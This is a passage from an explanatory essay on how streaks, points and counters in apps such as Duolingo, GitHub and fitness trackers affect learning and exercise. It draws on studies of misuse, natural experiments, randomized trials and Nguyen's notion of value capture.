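This kind of study cannot measure how common such cases are. All 15 interviewees had misused the app because the researchers accepted only people who had. About 21% of the forum material consisted of complaints about misuse, but this is not the share of learners who misuse Duolingo, because the researchers had searched for words like "cheat" and most learners probably never posted on the forum. The researchers also counted 487 mentions of poor well-being and 336 of reduced learning in the forum sample, but some posts drew over 300 comments, so one argument could have contributed many of those mentions.

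The study may also miss many cases because, as Hadi Mogavi and colleagues acknowledge, identifying misuse depends largely on whether users notice it. A woman who has collected easy points for two years and believes her Spanish is improving has no reason to complain on a forum. Duolingo could make a better estimate from its own records by taking a random sample of learners and examining which lessons earned them their points.

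### Why easy lessons pay best

If every lesson earns the same number of points, learners earn points fastest by doing the lessons they can finish fastest. Suppose each lesson earns 10 points, and a learner needs 90 seconds for a lesson she knows by heart but five minutes for a new one. She can earn 400 points an hour by repeating the old lesson and 120 by doing new ones. A new lesson would have to earn about 33 points to match the old lesson's hourly rate.

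Forum users found real loopholes in Duolingo's XP rules. One complained that people could repeat the first skill in timed practice and get the same XP each time. Another called repeating stories, which are short interactive dialogues, one of the easiest ways to climb the leagues. These loopholes date from 2021 or earlier, and Duolingo has changed its XP rules at least once, so it may have closed them.

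A newer feature increases the reward for speed. Siddiqui (2026), in *I love Duolingo, but its XP Boosts are driving me mad*, describes a chest that opens after a lesson and triples all points for the next ten minutes. The user cannot save the boost for later. In the example above, a user can finish either six old lessons or two new ones in ten minutes, earning 60 or 20 points. The boost raises these totals to 180 and 60, so the advantage of choosing old lessons grows from 40 points to 120. Siddiqui, who had used the app for over a year and likes its streaks, reports rushing through lessons during a boost to score points instead of taking time to learn.

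The boost can also keep people away. Siddiqui quotes a Reddit user who sometimes doesn't open Duolingo all day because they don't have 20 free minutes to use a boost. These are two people's experiences, but a company could easily overlook the Reddit user's, because total learning time would still rise if other users stayed longer.

Leagues spread the problem from one learner to another. If a few members of a group repeat easy lessons, the others need more points to keep their places. One interviewee was placed in a group where everyone had ten times as many points, felt sure they were all cheating, and decided to cheat "just once" to stay in the Diamond league. An honest learner in that group can ignore the ranking, and presumably many do, but it will be hardest for those who care most about their rank.

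### Test questions inside the lessons

Repetition can help learners because they forget words and need to see them again. Duolingo needed a measure other than lesson scores to find out which kinds of repetition help, because scores depend on what learners choose to study. For example, someone who only replays the first skill will get nearly everything right.

*Methods for Language Learning Assessment at Scale*, by Portnoff, Gustafson and colleagues, describes two such measures. All four researchers worked at Duolingo, and Gustafson had helped to build its growth model. At the time, the app had about 40 million monthly users, under a third of the number it had at the end of 2025. A course consisted of units of 25 to 30 skills, each built around a theme such as travel. Every skill had five levels, which taught the same material through increasingly hard exercises. Learners had to complete only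 the lowest level, where they might match a word to a picture. At higher levels, they had to translate whole sentences into Spanish.

The first measure was the Checkpoint Quiz, which some courses had at the end of each unit. It had 15 questions: seven on the unit just finished, seven on the next unit, and a final writing task. Learners had already answered the same seven questions on the finished unit before starting it, so the researchers could see which wrong answers had become right. Duolingo kept the quiz questions out of its lessons, gave no corrections, and let each learner take a quiz only once.

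For the second measure, Review Exercises, Duolingo chose lessons at random and added one exercise to each from three or five skills earlier in the course. Someone learning to talk about places might have to translate a sentence about animals. All courses had these exercises, and they produced roughly ten times as much data as the quizzes. They were also a weaker test, because the sentences came from ordinary lessons and nobody had checked how well they measured learning.

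The quiz data covered everyone who took two consecutive quizzes within four months, though the paper does not give the number of learners. Learners who had done more lessons at the optional levels were more likely to correctly answer questions on the second quiz that they had got wrong on the first. Completing one more level of a skill was associated with a bigger gain than doing one more story or practice session. Portnoff and colleagues recognized that keen learners might both do more optional work and learn faster. The data also excluded anyone who gave up before the second quiz.

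They therefore used two months of Review Exercises to compare learners who had all begun to repeat a skill at a higher level. Some had just repeated the lesson that the exercise came from, while others had stopped one lesson short of it. The two groups had made much the same choices, but those who had repeated the lesson answered correctly more often. The difference was statistically significant for the first repetition and in the same direction for later ones, perhaps with diminishing returns.

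The researchers conclude that the repetition caused the improvement. They are probably right, although learners chose where to stop, and some of the gain may come from having seen the same sentence before. This kind of comparison also provides little evidence about whether learners could use the words in conversation.

The useful practice, then, was going back over material in a harder form, which usually takes longer than replaying it in an easy one. A league that gives equal points for both pushes learners towards easy replays.

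Duolingo used the results to change the app, adding a prompt to continue to the next level and making the levels easier to understand. In A/B tests, people did over 10% more lessons at each optional level. This outcome still measured use, but the company had first checked that this kind of use taught people something. Portnoff and colleagues also suggested that Review Exercises could measure whether learning improved during an A/B test. By 2026, Duolingo was aiming its product tests at learning effectiveness as well as retention, according to Subscription Insider.

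All these comparisons are between Duolingo users. In Masters of Scale's *Duolingo's battle for learning in an AI world*, von Ahn said that the app is "about as effective as a classroom" and that the company's studies find its teaching improves every year. He didn't name a study, and a claim like this depends a great deal on who took the test, what it covered and how many people had dropped out by then. Imagine that 1,000 people start a course on an app and 100 finish, while 100 people start an evening class and 80 finish. If those who finish score equally well, the app and the class are equally effective for them, but a beginner in the class is eight times as likely to reach that level. However, the app is free, and many of its 1,000 beginners would never have signed up for a class.

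### Teaching a little less, for much longer

In the same interview, von Ahn said that engagement and learning mostly go together at Duolingo, because the time people put in matters most. He said an English speaker needs about 500 hours to learn Spanish and the method makes only a modest difference, just as it matters little whether someone exercises on a treadmill or an elliptical machine.

A classroom teacher can frustrate students somewhat because they have to be there. Duolingo's users are always one click from Instagram or TikTok, so the company has to keep the app easier and more entertaining than a class. As a result, CEO Luis von Ahn said, "We probably are teaching a little less." But he argued that learners spend much more time on the app, which is good for learning in the end. In an interview with Javed (2026), *Duolingo CEO Luis von Ahn on AI, User Motivation, and Expanding Beyond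 Languages*, he gave a similar answer to users who dislike the app's guilt-tripping reminders, saying that staying motivated is the hardest part of learning alone.

If "a little less" means 10% less per minute, the argument is strong. A learner needs only 11% more time to make up the loss, and one who studies twice as long learns 80% more. Many people find ten minutes a day far easier to manage than a class across town.

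The treadmill comparison is weaker. Portnoff and colleagues found that one kind of session was associated with more learning than another within the same app. The blogger leejo is a more extreme case. At ten minutes a day, leejo's 3,000-day streak would total the 500 hours that von Ahn says Spanish requires, but leejo says the later years probably taught nothing useful.

Showing that the whole app helps learners does not show that the next change to it will. Suppose a learner spends three times as long on Duolingo as she would in a class and learns 10% less per minute, so that she makes 2.7 times as much progress. The company then adds a feature that raises her time by 5% and lowers her progress per minute by 8%. Her total progress falls by 3.4%, to about 2.6 times that of the class. After five such features it has fallen by 16%, but she is still learning more than twice as much as in the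 class. Von Ahn could truthfully make the same argument after each feature, even though each one had reduced the learner's progress. By the fifth, however, she would be learning about 41% less per minute than in the class, which is more than "a little less".

The gains and losses also go to different people. In another invented example, 20 of 100 learners will study for 100 hours whatever the app is like, and the other 80 will quit after five hours. The company makes the app more entertaining, which lowers everyone's progress per minute by 10% but keeps the 80 for 15 hours each. Total learning rises by 20%, but the 20 committed learners, the only ones with much chance of becoming fluent, learn 10% less. Duolingo could reasonably decide that the trade is worthwhile, since its mission is to teach as many people as possible. The committed learners may disagree, but they cannot see that the company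 has made this trade.

Duolingo could settle much of this by randomly giving new learners different versions of the app, recording how much time they spend on it, and giving all of them, including those who quit, the same Spanish test after six months or a year. Review Exercises alone would not be enough, because only people who are still using the app see them. Suppose version A keeps 100 strong learners, who get 80% of the exercises right, while version B keeps 100 equally strong learners and 100 weaker ones, who get 60%. Version B would average 70% and seem to teach less well, even though nobody learned less from it. For the same reason, a version that drove struggling learners away would look better than it was. Paying people who had quit to take a test would be expensive, but Duolingo runs hundreds of experiments a week and could do it for a few of the most important ones.

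### The 2026 strategy

A February 2026 shareholder letter in Duolingo's *Form 8-K/A* (2026) explains why von Ahn accepted slower growth in bookings (sales counted when customers buy). The company had raised its income per user mainly by adding small amounts of friction, such as more advertisements and prompts to subscribe. It now believed this friction had contributed to slower user growth in 2025. Reducing it would cost more than $50 million in bookings, or about five percentage points of growth. Management expected bookings to grow by around 11% in 2026, compared with nearly 20% under the old approach.

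In the plan, Duolingo first promises to "teach languages better". It would let all learners answer most exercises by speaking, add a free type of speaking lesson, and extend its nine most popular language courses to B2, an upper-intermediate level at which it says people can get office work in the language. These are substantial improvements, and more speaking practice brings the app closer to what many learners want. But they are changes to what the app offers, and very few learners may reach B2 even in courses that go that far. The headline goal is 100 million daily active users in 2028, nearly double the 52.7 million of late 2025.

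The $50 million is therefore the price Duolingo put on user growth. Free users, who make up about 90% of the monthly total, also benefit because they see fewer advertisements. Von Ahn told Masters of Scale that putting users' education first will make the most money in the long run, though not in the short run. When asked about the tension between education and making money, he called himself an optimist and said he could not prove his claim.

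So far Duolingo is ahead of its target of 100 million daily users by the end of 2028, which requires growth of about 21% a year from 64.9 million. Daily active users grew by 23% in the second quarter, which Duolingo (2026) credited to product changes, marketing and a one-time event that gave people back their lost streaks. The event restored 15.4 million streaks, nearly eight million of them to people who had no active streak, and Subscription Insider warned that it made the 23% an unreliable guide to underlying growth. In the third quarter, the latest reported, growth reached 29% without another such event.

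Financial results were weaker, as the company had said they would be. Revenue rose by 13.7% to $309 million, 24/7 Wall St. reported, while operating income fell by 39%. Some shareholders are suing, alleging that statements about user growth trends misled them. Staff will receive their bonus if daily users grow by at least 25% in the fourth quarter, according to investor call notes in Longport's *DUOL (Trans)*. Management expects growth close to the third quarter's 29%.

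### Lily

Video Call could do more than any other feature to improve Duolingo's teaching. In it, a learner talks aloud with Lily, one of the app's cartoon characters, whose replies are generated by an AI model. The learner practices forming her own sentences and understanding answers she did not expect, which she cannot do by matching words to pictures. If the woman with the 120-day streak wants to talk to people in Spanish, ten minutes with Lily is probably a better measure of her progress than ten minutes of tapping through exercises.

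At first only subscribers to Max, Duolingo's most expensive plan, could use Video Call. Each call cost the company about $0.30, so one call a day would have cost about $110 a year per subscriber. Von Ahn said in November that the cost had fallen to well under one cent per call, mainly because Duolingo had switched to open-weight models, which companies can run themselves. Duolingo is now closing Max and moving Video Call to its cheaper Super plan, where about ten times as many people can use it.

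In the February letter, Duolingo called conversation practice a "critical learning feature", but it described Video Call's success in terms of sales, calling it one of the most commercially successful consumer AI products outside the companies that build the leading models. Sanders reported that, on the November call, management said A/B tests had shown that the move to Super was good for revenue. Duolingo has thus told investors what Lily costs, how many people can call and how the calls affect sales, but these figures don't measure whether learners are getting better at speaking.

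Counting calls or minutes would be an improvement, since people who practise speaking usually get better at it. But these counts could still mislead Duolingo if the company began adjusting Lily to make calls longer. A partner who understands any attempt at Spanish and never minds a mistake is pleasant to talk to and may suit a nervous beginner, but later she needs someone who asks what she meant. Duolingo could test whether Lily helps by giving some randomly chosen Super subscribers the feature a few months late, then having a Spanish speaker talk to people from both groups without knowing who had practised with Lily.

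## What happened when GitHub removed its streak counter

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, removed its streak counter for everyone on the same day. Although GitHub is not a self-improvement app, the removal provides a rare natural experiment on streaks, a real-world change that researchers can study almost as if they had designed it. By contrast, the tests that Duolingo's staff have described mostly made its streak easier to keep or harder to ignore.

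Until 19 May 2016, a developer's GitHub profile showed a calendar of daily activity with two counters below it, one for the current streak and one for the longest ever. To extend a streak, a developer had to make at least one contribution a day, such as saving a change to a project's code or reporting a bug. GitHub removed the counters that day but kept the calendar. In *More contributions on your profile* (2016), published the same day, it wrote that the new design "focuses on the work you're doing rather than the duration of your activity".

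Developers disagreed about the removal. A writer at freeCodeCamp, which teaches programming, had found that coding became second nature after a couple of weeks of daily contributions, and that getting started no longer required a café and loud music. The Next Web's *Dear GitHub* (2016) welcomed the end of a number that some developers used to boast.

### Long streaks, weekends and single contributions

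In *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020) used the public records of 433,138 developers to work out what each person's streak counter would have shown on any day. They compared behaviour before and after GitHub removed the counters, since no group of developers had kept them.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 14-day streaks that went on past 100 days | 4.4% | 2.0% |
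| Average length of streaks over 14 days | Nearly 26 days | 22 days |
| Weekend share of contributions, all developers | 21.88% | 21.79% |
| Weekend share, developers with a streak of 20 days or more | 24.33% | 23.99% |
| Days with a single contribution, within streaks of 60 days or more | 36% | 32% |

The top two rows compare streaks that began in the first ten weeks of 2016 with streaks that began in the same weeks of 2017. The other rows compare the year before the change with the year after.

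Long streaks became much rarer after GitHub removed its streak counters. The share of developers on a streak of more than 20 days began to fall immediately, in one of the largest drops in three years. The share on streaks of more than 200 days did not fall right away. Those developers may have no longer needed a counter to keep up the habit, or they may have kept count some other way. A browser add-on that restored the counters, listed by GNUzilla (2016), appeared within two weeks.

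Among developers with long streaks, only about three in every 1,000 contributions moved from the weekend to weekdays after the counter was removed. Moldon and colleagues estimated a much larger drop in weekend work around the time of the removal, of 3.7 percentage points using data from two weeks on either side. But the estimate was 9.9 points with one week on either side and 2.4 with three, so much of the drop may have been temporary. The American Memorial Day weekend, nine days after the removal, could explain some of it. When the researchers tested false removal dates, no earlier week in 2016 produced as large a drop, though some later weeks came close.

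Days with a single contribution are the best evidence that people were acting to keep the counter going, because one contribution was exactly enough to extend a streak. Anyone who codes daily will have some days like this, since the amount of work varies. But if people also make token contributions to save a streak, such days should be more common while a counter is displayed, and most common late in a long streak, when there is more to lose. The records fit this pattern. Before the change, more than 40% of days near the end of long streaks had a single contribution, compared with about 36% afterwards. Over a whole 100-day streak, the difference is about four days.

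Part of this difference may reflect who was still keeping streaks. Developers who reached 60 days without a counter may have been people with plenty of work to do. On the same day, GitHub also began letting developers show anonymous contributions to private projects on their calendars. A programmer who had added a small public change every evening because visitors to her profile could not see her paid work no longer needed to. In the public records, her streak would end and her single-contribution days would stop, even though she was working as much as before.

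Moldon and colleagues doubt that token contributions were useful, but they did not examine the code. Their records count a corrected spelling mistake and a repaired security flaw as one contribution each. To check whether quality changed, a researcher could ask experienced programmers to rate contributions from before and after GitHub removed the counter, without telling them the dates. The end of a streak is also poor evidence that someone gave up. A developer who rested on Sunday and returned on Monday lost her streak, but the rest may have improved her code.

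The study's evidence on personal goals is similarly unclear. More than 1,600 of the developers had copied a template for a challenge to code on 100 days in a row. Many stopped their streaks right after the counters vanished, which suggests that the counters had been helping them. But others still reached 100 days, and many of these stopped before day 105, as people had done before the change. They evidently didn't need GitHub's counter, and may have kept count with the template's daily journal. The records cannot show whether any of them became the programmers they had hoped to be.

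The researchers also think that developers copied their friends' streaks, but the evidence is mixed. In the year after the change, the correlation between mutual followers halved for streaks of 32 days or more but hardly changed for streaks of eight days or more.

### Breaking a streak

GitHub's records can't isolate the effect of a broken streak, because someone who misses a day may be ill, busy or losing interest, and any of these also makes her less likely to return the next day. In *On or Off Track*, Silverman and Barasch (2022) avoided this problem by having people do the same things and changing only how an app recorded what they did. Their seven studies had more than 4,000 participants in total.

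INSEAD Knowledge's *Consumer Streaks Are Motivating* describes a study in which everyone did four strength exercises in a row. The app logged all four for some people but told others that it had not logged the last one, though everyone knew they had done all four. Of those with an intact streak, 66% chose to do another strength exercise, compared with 58% of those with a broken one.

In another study, participants answered questions in Portuguese or Hawaiian, and the app highlighted only some participants' records. Those on a streak of Portuguese questions were more likely to continue if the app pointed the streak out, while those who had broken one were less likely to continue if the app pointed that out. So after breaking a streak, a learner can be less motivated with a visible counter than without one.

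Silverman and Barasch attribute this to people adopting the streak as a goal in itself, alongside their original one. In UDaily's *How streaks motivate us*, Silverman says that a person who breaks a streak has both missed something she likes doing and failed to keep the streak alive. The effect was stronger when people blamed themselves for the break than when they could blame something like an app malfunction. These results show how easily a counter gives people a second goal, but not that it replaces the first, which would be value capture.

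In a study with a gaming app, the researchers let half of the people with broken streaks repair them by playing a certain type of game again, Silverman told Charles Schwab's podcast *Choiceology*. These people were more likely to keep playing than those who couldn't repair their streaks, but less likely than those whose streaks were intact. This supports the idea behind Duolingo's offers to restore lost streaks. Companies can also charge for this, since almost half of participants were willing to do something unpleasant, such as watch an advertisement, to keep or repair a streak. Barasch told University of Colorado Boulder (2023) that streaks are a win-win, because people who log an activity are usually pushing themselves to accomplish something. This is true as long as the logged activity still helps them accomplish it.

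Most of these streaks were a few actions long and lasted minutes. In the exercise study, people who abandoned strength exercises switched to another type of exercise. An early summary of Silverman's work, in Baker Retailing Center's *Funded PhD Research*, also reported that the harm from breaking a streak faded with time. These studies don't show that a learner who loses a 300-day streak will give up Spanish.

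A much larger trial, in Peru, found no sign of discouragement. In *Streaking to Success*, Aulagnon, Cristia and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned the households of 60,000 primary school pupils to receive different messages from a maths app, or none, over six weeks of the summer holiday. The messages were either personalized reminders, generic reminders or updates on the pupil's streak of completed weekly exercises. Only 5.3% of the pupils without messages used the app at all. Personalized reminders raised this share by 3.8 percentage points and streak messages by 2.8. But among pupils who used the app, streak messages had the larger effect, raising the share of weeks in which they used it from about 32% to 41%.

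Pupils in the streak group did not stay away longer than those who got personalized reminders. This may be partly because the streaks were weekly and the messages encouraged pupils who had lost one to start another. The educational site Khan Academy had dropped its streaks in 2021 because it worried about pupils who lost them through no fault of their own.

The Peruvian trial also measured learning with a maths test afterwards. The streak group scored 0.13 to 0.17 standard deviations above the group that got no messages, enough to move an average pupil to about the 55th or 57th percentile. Only 1,503 pupils took the test, and the streak group did not score significantly higher than the groups that received reminders. Still, this is evidence that a streak can increase learning as well as use, at least over six weeks and when the streak counts full sets of 30 exercises.

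### Paying for streaks

Marissa Sharif, a marketing researcher at the Wharton School, and colleagues including Silverman and Barasch tested whether rewards for consecutive actions make people persist. *The Motivating Power of Streaks* reports their six experiments, which had 4,493 participants. Sharif told Knowledge at Wharton that people repeatedly chose between a dull task, such as typing out CAPTCHAs, and something more fun, such as a comedy clip. In one experiment, some earned a flat 3 cents per task. Others earned 1 cent for the first task, 2 for the second in a row and 3 for the third, and lost their progress if they chose the clip. People did more work under the streak scheme, even though it paid 6 cents for three tasks in a row and the flat scheme paid 9.

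People kept working because the requirement to do tasks consecutively made them more committed to earning as much as they could. Rising pay did not explain the result. They were committed to the earnings, and nobody in these experiments was trying to get better at solving CAPTCHAs. A language app that awards points for consecutive lessons might likewise strengthen a learner's commitment to points.

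Streak pay had no such advantage in a longer experiment on meditation. In *Should Individuals Choose Their Own Incentives?*, Woerner, Romagnoli and colleagues (2021) offered students in Amsterdam short daily sessions for 36 days. One group earned €2 per session and another earned €8 for every three days in a row. Both groups averaged 22.7 sessions, about twice the 11.5 for unpaid students. Streak pay worked better for students who already valued meditation most, and flat pay worked better for those who valued it least. So streaks may suit motivated people better than the reluctant beginners companies hope to help. The researchers found no long-term effect of either payment after it ended.

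### When a streak does more good than harm

Both lines of research make sense if a streak makes people more likely to continue while it lasts and less likely to resume once it breaks. The streak's overall effect depends on the size of each change. Suppose that without a counter, a learner practises on 80% of days, whatever she did the day before. With a counter, she practises on 95% of days after she has practised the day before. After a missed day, her chance of practising is q. In the long run, she practises on q/(q + 0.05) of all days.

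If q is 50%, she practises on 91% of days, so the counter helps her even though breaks discourage her. If q is 20%, she practises on 80% of days, the same as without the counter, and if q is 10%, she practises on only 67%. The counter does harm only if a missed day cuts her chance of practising the next day from 80% to less than 20%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that streaks could help many people on balance, despite the results on broken streaks. The exceptions would be people who quit for good after a break.

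A short A/B test would make the counter look better than it is. If each learner had a 95% chance of continuing each day, about half would get through two weeks without a break, so the test would record most of the benefit and little of the harm.

### Habits that outlast the counter

Designers who want people to keep practising without a counter should first make a missed day matter less. Silverman pointed to the fitness company Peloton, which counts weekly streaks as well as daily ones, so someone who misses Tuesday can still keep her weekly streak. A running total of days practised cannot be broken, but it would probably motivate people less, because the extra persistence in Sharif's experiments came from requiring consecutive days.

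An app can also reward people for returning after a miss. Katy Milkman helped run a trial of 53 ways to get people to go to the gym more often. The most successful gave people a small extra reward for not missing two planned workouts in a row. In the model above, this kind of reward raises q directly.

A streak could also have a set end, as it did for the coders who stopped soon after day 100. Alison Nicholson, a Duolingo user in Spain, had no such end point. She told the podcast that she had finished the Spanish course but kept practising, partly because she could not face losing a streak of more than 1,000 days. She had sometimes rushed through a lesson at a quarter to midnight. She was thinking of stopping at 1,500 days, since she would learn more by chatting to people in her village. When she finished the course, Duolingo could have asked whether she still wanted the counter and suggested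 those conversations instead.

If Duolingo hid the streak counter from some long-term users to see whether they still needed it, some would practise less often. GitHub's single-contribution days suggest that part of the lost practice would be practice people did only to keep their streaks, so a drop in visits alone would not be a reason to restore the counter.

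## Step counts and activity rings in fitness trackers

Fitness trackers start with a better proxy for users' goals than language apps do. Step counts measure walking, which happens whether or not anyone opens an app, while lesson counts measure app use. Duolingo could make a streak easier to keep by requiring less practice, but a fitness tracker can't make 1,000 steps take much less walking. Researchers have also measured how step counts relate to illness and death, while Duolingo has published nothing comparable about streaks and fluency.

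Tracker companies also have engagement metrics, such as how many days people wear the device or how often they open its app, and these can change independently of step counts. A woman who walks to work and never looks at her tracker has a high step count but low engagement. The Apple Watch shows activity as three rings that fill up over the day, for calories burned by moving, minutes of brisk exercise, and hours in which the wearer stood up. Like step counts, the rings mostly measure what the user does away from the screen.

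### The 10,000-step target

The best-known goal in fitness tracking, 10,000 steps a day, began as marketing. Fortune (2025) traces it to the manpo-kei, a Japanese pedometer sold ahead of the 1964 Tokyo Olympics. The name means roughly "10,000-step meter". CORDIS's *How many steps do we actually need a day?* also calls the figure a marketing slogan, and puts the distance at about 8 kilometres.

A slogan can still be good advice. *Daily steps and health outcomes in adults* (2025), a review in The Lancet Public Health by Ding Ding of the University of Sydney and colleagues, covers 57 studies that counted adults' steps with a wearable device and then followed their health. The review combines the results of 31 of them. The table compares people who took 7,000 steps a day with people who took 2,000.

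| Outcome | Lower risk at 7,000 steps | Studies | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 47% | 14 | Moderate |
| Developing cardiovascular disease | 25% | 6 | Moderate |
| Death from cardiovascular disease | 47% | 3 | Low |
| Developing cancer | 6% (not statistically significant) | 2 | Low |
| Death from cancer | 37% | 3 | Moderate |
| Type 2 diabetes | 14% | 4 | Moderate |
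| Dementia | 38% | 2 | Moderate |
| Depressive symptoms | 22% | 3 | Moderate |
| Falls | 28% | 4 | Very low |

For death from any cause, cardiovascular disease, dementia and falls, steps beyond around 5,000 to 7,000 bring smaller reductions in risk. For the other outcomes in the table, risk keeps falling at the same rate as steps increase. The reviewers conclude that 10,000 steps is still a reasonable target for people who are already active, and that 7,000 may be more realistic for others.

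Going from 3,000 steps to 5,000 probably does a person much more good than going from 10,000 to 12,000, but a tracker adds 2,000 to the total in both cases. Someone who treats the count as a score may miss this difference. This is a mild case of the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

These studies also observed people without changing how much they walked. Someone with undiagnosed heart failure walks less because of it and is more likely to die, so part of the 47% may come from illness reducing steps. The review lists this kind of confounding as a limitation, along with the small number of studies for most outcomes and the lack of separate results by age. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre adds that the participants were generally healthy, so the figures do not readily apply to people with chronic conditions. Even so, step counts have better evidence than any other proxy in a popular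 self-improvement app.

### A tracker that went with less weight loss

A tracker that measures a good proxy will not necessarily help the person who wears it. *Effect of Wearable Technology Combined With a Lifestyle Intervention* (Jakicic, Davis et al., JAMA, 2016) reports a two-year trial called IDEA at the University of Pittsburgh, which enrolled 471 overweight or obese adults aged 18 to 35. All of them received a low-calorie diet, an exercise plan and group counselling. After six months, one group began recording their food and exercise on a website, and the other got an upper-arm device that measured activity and energy use, with software for recording food.

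The researchers had planned the trial to detect an extra loss of 2.3 kg in the group with the device. After two years, that group had instead lost 2.4 kg less than the website group, an average of 3.5 kg compared with 5.9 kg.

Some of the gap arose before anyone had a device. At six months, the website group had lost 8.6 kg and the group that would later get devices had lost 8.0 kg, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After that, the website group regained 2.7 kg and the device group 4.5 kg, so about 1.8 kg of the gap arose after the devices were introduced.

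Nobody knows why. People who saw how much they had exercised may have felt free to eat more. The device group reported cutting more calories than the website group, which counts against this explanation, but self-reports of food are unreliable. Measured activity, fitness and body fat did not differ significantly between the groups. The device may also have had little chance to help. Of the 237 people assigned to it, 191 received one and wore it at least once, and the median wearer used it on 170 of about 550 days, for around four hours on each of those days.

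People in the website group also tracked their exercise, but had to enter it by hand. IDEA therefore compares two ways of keeping records rather than tracking with no tracking. Typing in a workout may make people think about their week in a way that an automatic reading does not. The trial also concerned weight, which depends heavily on food, so a person can walk more and become healthier while weighing the same.

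### Points, money and a daily text message

A later trial, BE ACTIVE, aimed only to get people walking. Alexander Fanaroff, a cardiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues published it in Circulation as *Effect of Gamification, Financial Incentives, or Both to Increase Physical Activity* (2024). They enrolled 1,062 people with heart disease or a high risk of it, with an average age of 67. Everyone received a Fitbit and chose a goal of raising their daily steps by a third to a half, or by at least 1,500. Participants walked about 5,000 steps a day at the start, and the trial excluded anyone who already walked 7,500.

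The researchers then randomly assigned participants to four groups. The control group received a daily text about the previous day's steps. A second group also played a game. Players started each week with 70 points, lost 10 for every day below the goal, and moved up or down among five levels depending on their weekly total. They also chose a friend or relative to receive a weekly email about the player's progress. A third group had $14 placed in an account each week and lost $2 for every day they missed the goal. The fourth group had both the game and the money. The rewards stopped after a year, and the researchers followed everyone for six more months.

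Fanaroff (2024), in *Rigorous Testing of Behavior Change Interventions*, gave the average increase in daily steps for each group.

| Group | Increase during the year of rewards | Increase in the six months afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Daily text only | 1,418 | 1,245 |
| Game | 1,954 | 1,708 |
| Money | 1,915 | 1,576 |
| Game and money | 2,297 | 1,831 |

During the year, the game group took 538 more steps a day than the control group, the money group took 492 more, and the group given both took 868 more. After the rewards ended, the game group kept about 85% of its advantage and the other two groups kept about two thirds of theirs. Only the combined group's lead was still statistically significant, though the game group's narrowly missed, with a p-value of 0.0171 against a threshold of 0.017.

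The control group's increase is more surprising. Its members had a Fitbit, a chosen goal and a text message, and they added 1,418 steps, more than two and a half times what the game added. Some of this increase may have appeared without any intervention, and there was no group without a tracker to check this against. The researchers measured each person's starting level in a single week and admitted only people below 7,500 steps, so they will have measured some people in an unusually inactive week. But any such error applies equally to all four groups, so it doesn't affect the comparisons between them.

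Ryu, Farraday and colleagues (2025), in *What motivates participants*, interviewed 55 people from the three groups with rewards, choosing those whose steps had risen most and least. Few thought highly of the points or the $2. Some of the players whose steps had risen least did not know they were in a game. People talked more about accountability, and one who had been paid said the real incentive was that "somebody was watching me". These are recollections from people at the two extremes, and the randomized comparison shows that the rewards did increase steps.

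In the interviews, people also described gaming their step counts by parking further from the entrance, taking extra walks and going round the grocery store several times. Walking to reach a number is still exercise, whereas a Duolingo user who replays the first lesson at midnight learns almost nothing. One participant spoke of needing "10,000 steps today", although the trial had asked everyone to set a personal goal.

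BE ACTIVE did not measure whether anyone became healthier. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Incentives Prompt Increased Daily Walking in Patients at Risk for Heart Disease* (2024), Fanaroff estimated from observational studies that an extra 500 steps would lower the risk of death by 6%. The Lancet review's 47% reduction over 5,000 steps also works out to about 6% per 500, if each 500 steps lowers the risk by the same proportion. But both estimates assume that people nudged into walking benefit as much as people who always walked. Fanaroff wants the next study to be a large trial that measures clinical outcomes, which would test that assumption.

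Other trials have generally found that games increase step counts, but their results differ on how long the increase lasts. ENGAGE, a trial of 500 people from lower-income neighbourhoods, compared ways of setting goals within a game. Steps increased most among people who chose their own goal and started on it immediately, according to *Advancements and challenges in methodological approaches for game-based health interventions*. Duolingo, by contrast, replaced the user's own daily points goal with one lesson for everybody. In BE FIT, a trial of 200 adults who played with their families, players reached their goals less often after the game ended. *Effectiveness of mHealth-Based Gamified Interventions on Physical Activity in Older Adults* reports gains that mostly persisted at follow-up.

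Many earlier studies combined games with cash rewards, according to *Is Gamification the New Panacea for Health Behavioral Changes?*, so it was hard to know which had worked. A newer eight-week trial, *A Gamified Mobile Health Intervention to Promote Physical Activity*, better isolated the effect of the game. Two groups of college students used the same app and wearable with the same activity goals, but only one group had the game. That group was more active, stuck to the programme better and improved on some measures of fitness and body composition. The trial was short and its participants were young, but it measured physical changes as well as steps.

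### Does counting spoil the walk?

People who count their steps may walk more but enjoy it less. *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes six experiments, published in 2016, in which Duke marketing professor Jordan Etkin tested this.

In one of Etkin's experiments, 95 students recorded their thoughts during a day of walking. Etkin offered some of them a pedometer, which all but four accepted, and told them to check it regularly. The rest wore one with the display taped over and believed they were testing its comfort. The students who could see their steps walked further and enjoyed it less. In a second version with 100 people, some were told to check only if they wanted to, and 71% of those later reported checking regularly. Again, the people who could see their steps walked further and enjoyed it less. Walking also felt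 more like work to them, and they were less happy and satisfied at the end of the day.

Etkin found the same pattern with colouring and reading. In the first experiment, 105 students coloured shapes, and those who were told how many they had finished coloured more, but less creatively. In another, 236 people read for eight minutes, with or without a page count, and then for two more minutes without one. Those who had seen a count read less in the last two minutes. In the final experiment, with 66 people, readers who could check their progress read more pages but were less likely to continue afterwards. Since they had already read more, some may have stopped because they had read enough.

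In an experiment with 310 readers, Etkin found that page counts reduced enjoyment when she described reading as fun or didn't describe it at all, but not when she described it as useful and educational. If this carries over to walking, a step count would do little harm to someone who walks on a doctor's orders and more to someone who walks for pleasure.

BE ACTIVE participants were still walking more six months after the points and money ended, but they kept their Fitbits and still received a daily text about their steps. Etkin removed the measurement itself, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. No one knows how much the BE ACTIVE participants would have walked without the Fitbits, and Etkin's experiments, which lasted between a few minutes and a day, were too short to show this.

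### Value capture

In Nguyen's value capture, a walker loses sight of why she walks, which is different from losing some enjoyment. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's European holiday with two friends. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goals. Nguyen suspects they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than opera.

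Nguyen thinks a number can override a walker's richer values partly because it is easier to use. "I need 3,000 more steps" is a clear reason that the walker can defend to herself and her friends, while her reasons for a long dinner are vague and depend on the evening.

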